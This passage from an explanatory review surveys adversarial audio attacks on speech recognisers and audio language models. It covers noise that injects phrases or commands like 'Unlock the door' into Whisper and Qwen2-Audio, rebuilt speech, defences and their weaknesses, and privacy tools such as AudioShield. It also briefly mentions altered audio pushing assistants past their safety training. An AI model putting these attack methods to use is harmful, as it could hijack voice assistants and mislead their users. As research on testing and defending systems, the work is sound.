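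They also tested three of the models by playing the sounds through a loudspeaker. Adding a phrase worked in 91.5% of plays and replacing the transcript in 89.5%. In the office and the flat, the loudspeaker stood only 10 to 20 cm from the laptop picking up the sound. In a car at 40 to 50 miles an hour, the rates were between 73% and 83%.

For these tests Liu and colleagues shaped the sounds to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. Twenty people, who did not know that any clip was an attack, rated how natural each clip seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "neutral / unsure". Real sounds averaged 4.1 and attack sounds between 2.4 and 2.9. Listeners also rated how unusual the clips seemed, giving real sounds 1.7 and attack sounds 2.8 to 3.4. The researchers conclude that the attack sounds could plausibly blend into everyday settings, but the ratings suggest that many listeners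 would find them odd. Even so, an odd notification tone may not make anyone suspect the transcript. The study's decibel figures show how far each sound departs from the one it imitates, not how loud it was in the room.

The altered transcripts also affected software that relied on them. After receiving the added phrase, an open-source voice assistant that uses Whisper told a user who had asked for the capital of the United States that it was Albuquerque. A note-taking program reported that next week's meeting had been cancelled, although nobody had said so.

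Zoom's transcription service, running during the same conversation with the voice assistant, transcribed only the user's real question. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the sound is hard to perceive, but Zoom's software is not a human listener. The simpler explanation is that a sound made for Whisper did not work on Zoom's recogniser.

Others have kept trying to hide noise under the speech. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) reports that making such noise less noticeable took far more computation but also helped it survive playback better. Protopopov had not expected the improvement, which conflicts with the 2019 and 2023 experiments, where masking made attacks less reliable in real rooms.

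### Assistants that listen directly

Some assistants pass sound to a language model without first transcribing it. Developers often build them with a public encoder and keep the rest of the system private. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) tested whether an attacker could succeed knowing only the encoder. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open Alibaba model that uses Whisper's encoder, without using the language model's parameters.

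In this December 2025 study, the researchers made one noise for each target phrase, meant to make the model output exactly that phrase when added to any recording. Averaged over three collections of speech, this worked 92.6% of the time for "Unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen", where they also accepted common misspellings of the name. The noise's peak was again limited to 2% of full scale, and random noise with the same peak never worked. The researchers fed in files directly and judged audibility from plots, not from listeners. They tested only an open model, so the threat to a private assistant with the same encoder is an inference, though a reasonable one.

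Ziv and colleagues also cite several studies in which altered audio pushed assistants past their safety training.

### Noise for someone who is still talking

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system for live speech that is a compromise between universal noise and noise made for each recording. It listens to the first seconds of a sentence, asks a language model to guess the next words, and generates three seconds of noise to play over what follows. The researchers trained it using the parameters of Wav2Vec 2.0 and tested it with direct input, with the noise at a tenth of the speech's amplitude.

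In the main result, the noise raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%, while white noise at the same level had almost no effect. That figure assumes the noise is ready instantly, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. With a delay of half a second or a second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%, depending on how much speech the system had heard. A fixed universal noise reached between 10% and 19% under the same delays.

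The role of the guessed words is also unclear. The system did better with the language model's guess than with the recogniser's own transcript of the words that actually came next, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from predicting speech. An attack that had the whole recording and the correct transcript reached only 17%, less than the system did. That attack was probably weak, because with more information it should have done at least as well.

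The noise partly transferred to HuBERT, a recogniser of similar design, with error rates of up to 19%. On Whisper small, the error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues did not run a listening test. Noise at a tenth of the speech's amplitude is as loud as the noise in Carlini and Wagner's music examples.

### Speech rebuilt with the errors inside

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, had much more success against Whisper by not adding noise to the recording. Their June 2026 attack converts a recording into the internal features of a speech network, alters those features slightly, and rebuilds the sound from them. The attacker needs the parameters of one public model, Whisper small, and tests the result on models that were not used to find the alterations.

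Whisper small had a word error rate of 75.4% on the rebuilt speech, compared with 6.6% on a rebuilt version that was not optimised to cause errors. On the same optimised files, the word error rate was 53.0% for Whisper large, 42.1% for Wav2Vec 2.0 and 39.8% for HuBERT. All of these results are untargeted.

No decibel figure applies, because there is no separate noise to measure. Ten volunteers compared 100 pairs of original and altered clips and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they transcribed the altered clips, they got 5.5% of the words wrong. The study doesn't mention including pairs of identical clips, which would have shown how often listeners report a difference that isn't there.

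In a small over-the-air test with 100 sentences from three speakers, phones recorded the clips from a loudspeaker. The recogniser got 78.2% of the words wrong on the altered clips, against 7.5% on unaltered clips played the same way. Liao and colleagues call this test preliminary, and they ran it only indoors with the phone facing the loudspeaker.

Private models built on public ones may be even more exposed. *TransferBreaker* reports that noise crafted on a public base model works on private fine-tuned versions almost as well as if the attacker had their parameters. A company that adapts an open recogniser to its own customers therefore can't rely on secrecy to protect the adapted version.

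### Defences and their price

A defence has to keep ordinary transcripts almost as accurate as before, because nearly all the speech a recogniser processes is harmless. Olivier and Raj tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to every recording before transcription, on the Whisper base model. Smoothing cut the word error rate from 90.3% to 35.6% under crafted noise at 1.8% of the speech's amplitude, but raised it from 3.4% to 9.6% on unaltered speech. Adding 50% more random noise made both figures worse.

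Liao and colleagues compared eight newer defences on Whisper small. Four are versions of adversarial training. The other four are a filter that removes high frequencies, the WaveGuard processing from 2021, AudioPure, which cleans the sound with a generative model, and a method they call PVP Vote. The table gives word error rates on English audiobooks. "Noise under the speech" is an attack computed in many small steps, and the silencing sound is the one from Raina and colleagues.

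| Defence | Ordinary speech | Noise under the speech | Silencing sound | Rebuilt speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7% to 5.9% | 8.1% to 9.8% | 5.9% to 6.1% | 67.2% to 71.3% |
| High-frequency filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 45.6% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

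Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the effect of the silencing sound. It did much less against a stronger version of the noise attack, which still caused error rates of 30% to 39%. The attackers in this comparison had also crafted all their attacks on the undefended model, without accounting for any defence. Simple defences had also looked strong under such conditions in 2018, until attackers took them into account.

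None of the eight stopped the rebuilt speech. Liao and colleagues argue that the other defences are designed for small changes added to the waveform, and that their attack makes a different kind of change.

The harm to accuracy in other languages is harder to judge. In the same comparison, the character error rate on ordinary Mandarin was 27.7% with AudioPure and 6.3% without it. But the rate was only 6.0% for Mandarin recordings that started with the silencing sound and then went through AudioPure. An attack should not make transcripts more accurate, so one of those figures is probably a mistake.

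The defence that needs the least computation varies the precision with which a computer stores numbers. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) run a recogniser at a precision chosen at random for each recording, either the usual 32 bits or one of two 16-bit formats. The rounding differs slightly between formats, which hardly matters for ordinary speech but can disrupt noise tuned to one format. Files altered to fool one of the nine near-identical copies of DeepSpeech never fooled the others, which pointed to a similar sensitivity.

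The defence barely reduced accuracy for most of the models that Pizarro and colleagues tested. Whisper's error rate on clean audiobooks stayed at 2.0%. The worst case was a recogniser with recurrent layers, whose error rate rose from 2.9% to 3.8%. The researchers can also run all three formats and flag a recording when the transcripts disagree. They report that combining this check with a second detector forced attackers who knew about the defence to add very noticeable noise.

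PVP Vote in Liao and colleagues' comparison appears to be a version of this method that takes a vote between formats. It did no harm there either, but it was by far the weakest defence against the silencing sound and gave little protection against noise under the speech. Changing the precision may disrupt noise that only just works, such as noise made to force one exact sentence, but do little against an attack that succeeds with any large error.

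### Noise as protection

In 2018 The Gradient imagined a device that would keep a conversation from being transcribed. Raina and colleagues suggest that their silencing sound could protect private recordings, but admit it could also hide hate speech from automatic moderation. The protection would work only if the eavesdropper used the right Whisper model.

In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) present AudioShield, a program that protects speech without knowledge of the eavesdropper's recogniser. It rebuilds the user's speech through a network and makes the same change to the network's internal features every time. Jin and Cao's team computed that change on an open version of Deep Speech 2 and then tested it on commercial services. These tests are the strongest recent evidence about such products. The team counted a recording as protected if the service got at least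 half of its characters wrong.

| Service | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Word error rate, protected speech | Recordings protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.1% | 90.1% | 90.6% |
| Amazon | 2.6% | 82.5% | 77.8% |
| iFlytek | 3.4% | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Alibaba | 3.0% | 87.7% | 81.1% |

Whisper's large-v3 model failed on 85.4% of the recordings. The researchers left out the few recordings for which a service returned nothing. The errors often changed the meaning completely, as when iFlytek transcribed "one season, they might do well" as "most of the time".

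They also played protected clips to three voice assistants, ten clips at each distance, and kept the best result from three plays. At 10 cm the protection worked for all ten clips on Google Assistant and Apple's Siri, but for only four on Amazon's Alexa. At 50 cm it worked for five clips on Google Assistant, eight on Siri and three on Alexa.

AudioShield's changes to speech are audible. Forty-nine listeners rated the quality of its speech 2.9 out of 5 on average. An automatic measure scored it 2.5, against 4.0 for ordinary speech. Listeners gave three earlier universal noises, including the 2019 one by Neekhara and colleagues, 1.2 to 1.6. They rated quality and did not write down the words, so the ratings don't measure how much of a protected conversation they would have understood.

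AudioShield also delays speech by about 0.4 seconds, which people on a call may notice. In a live test over Zoom, it protected 80% of the clips, and 36 listeners rated the sound 3.6. Jin and colleagues report that it resisted countermeasures better than the earlier noises. But an eavesdropper who stores the calls may later be able to transcribe them with a better recogniser.

The way a patient speaks can help to detect dementia, but the words in a medical recording may reveal who the patient is. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) aims to stop recognisers from transcribing the words, and other software from identifying the speaker, without disturbing the rhythm and intonation that doctors need. Some of the eavesdroppers it considers know part or all of the models involved.
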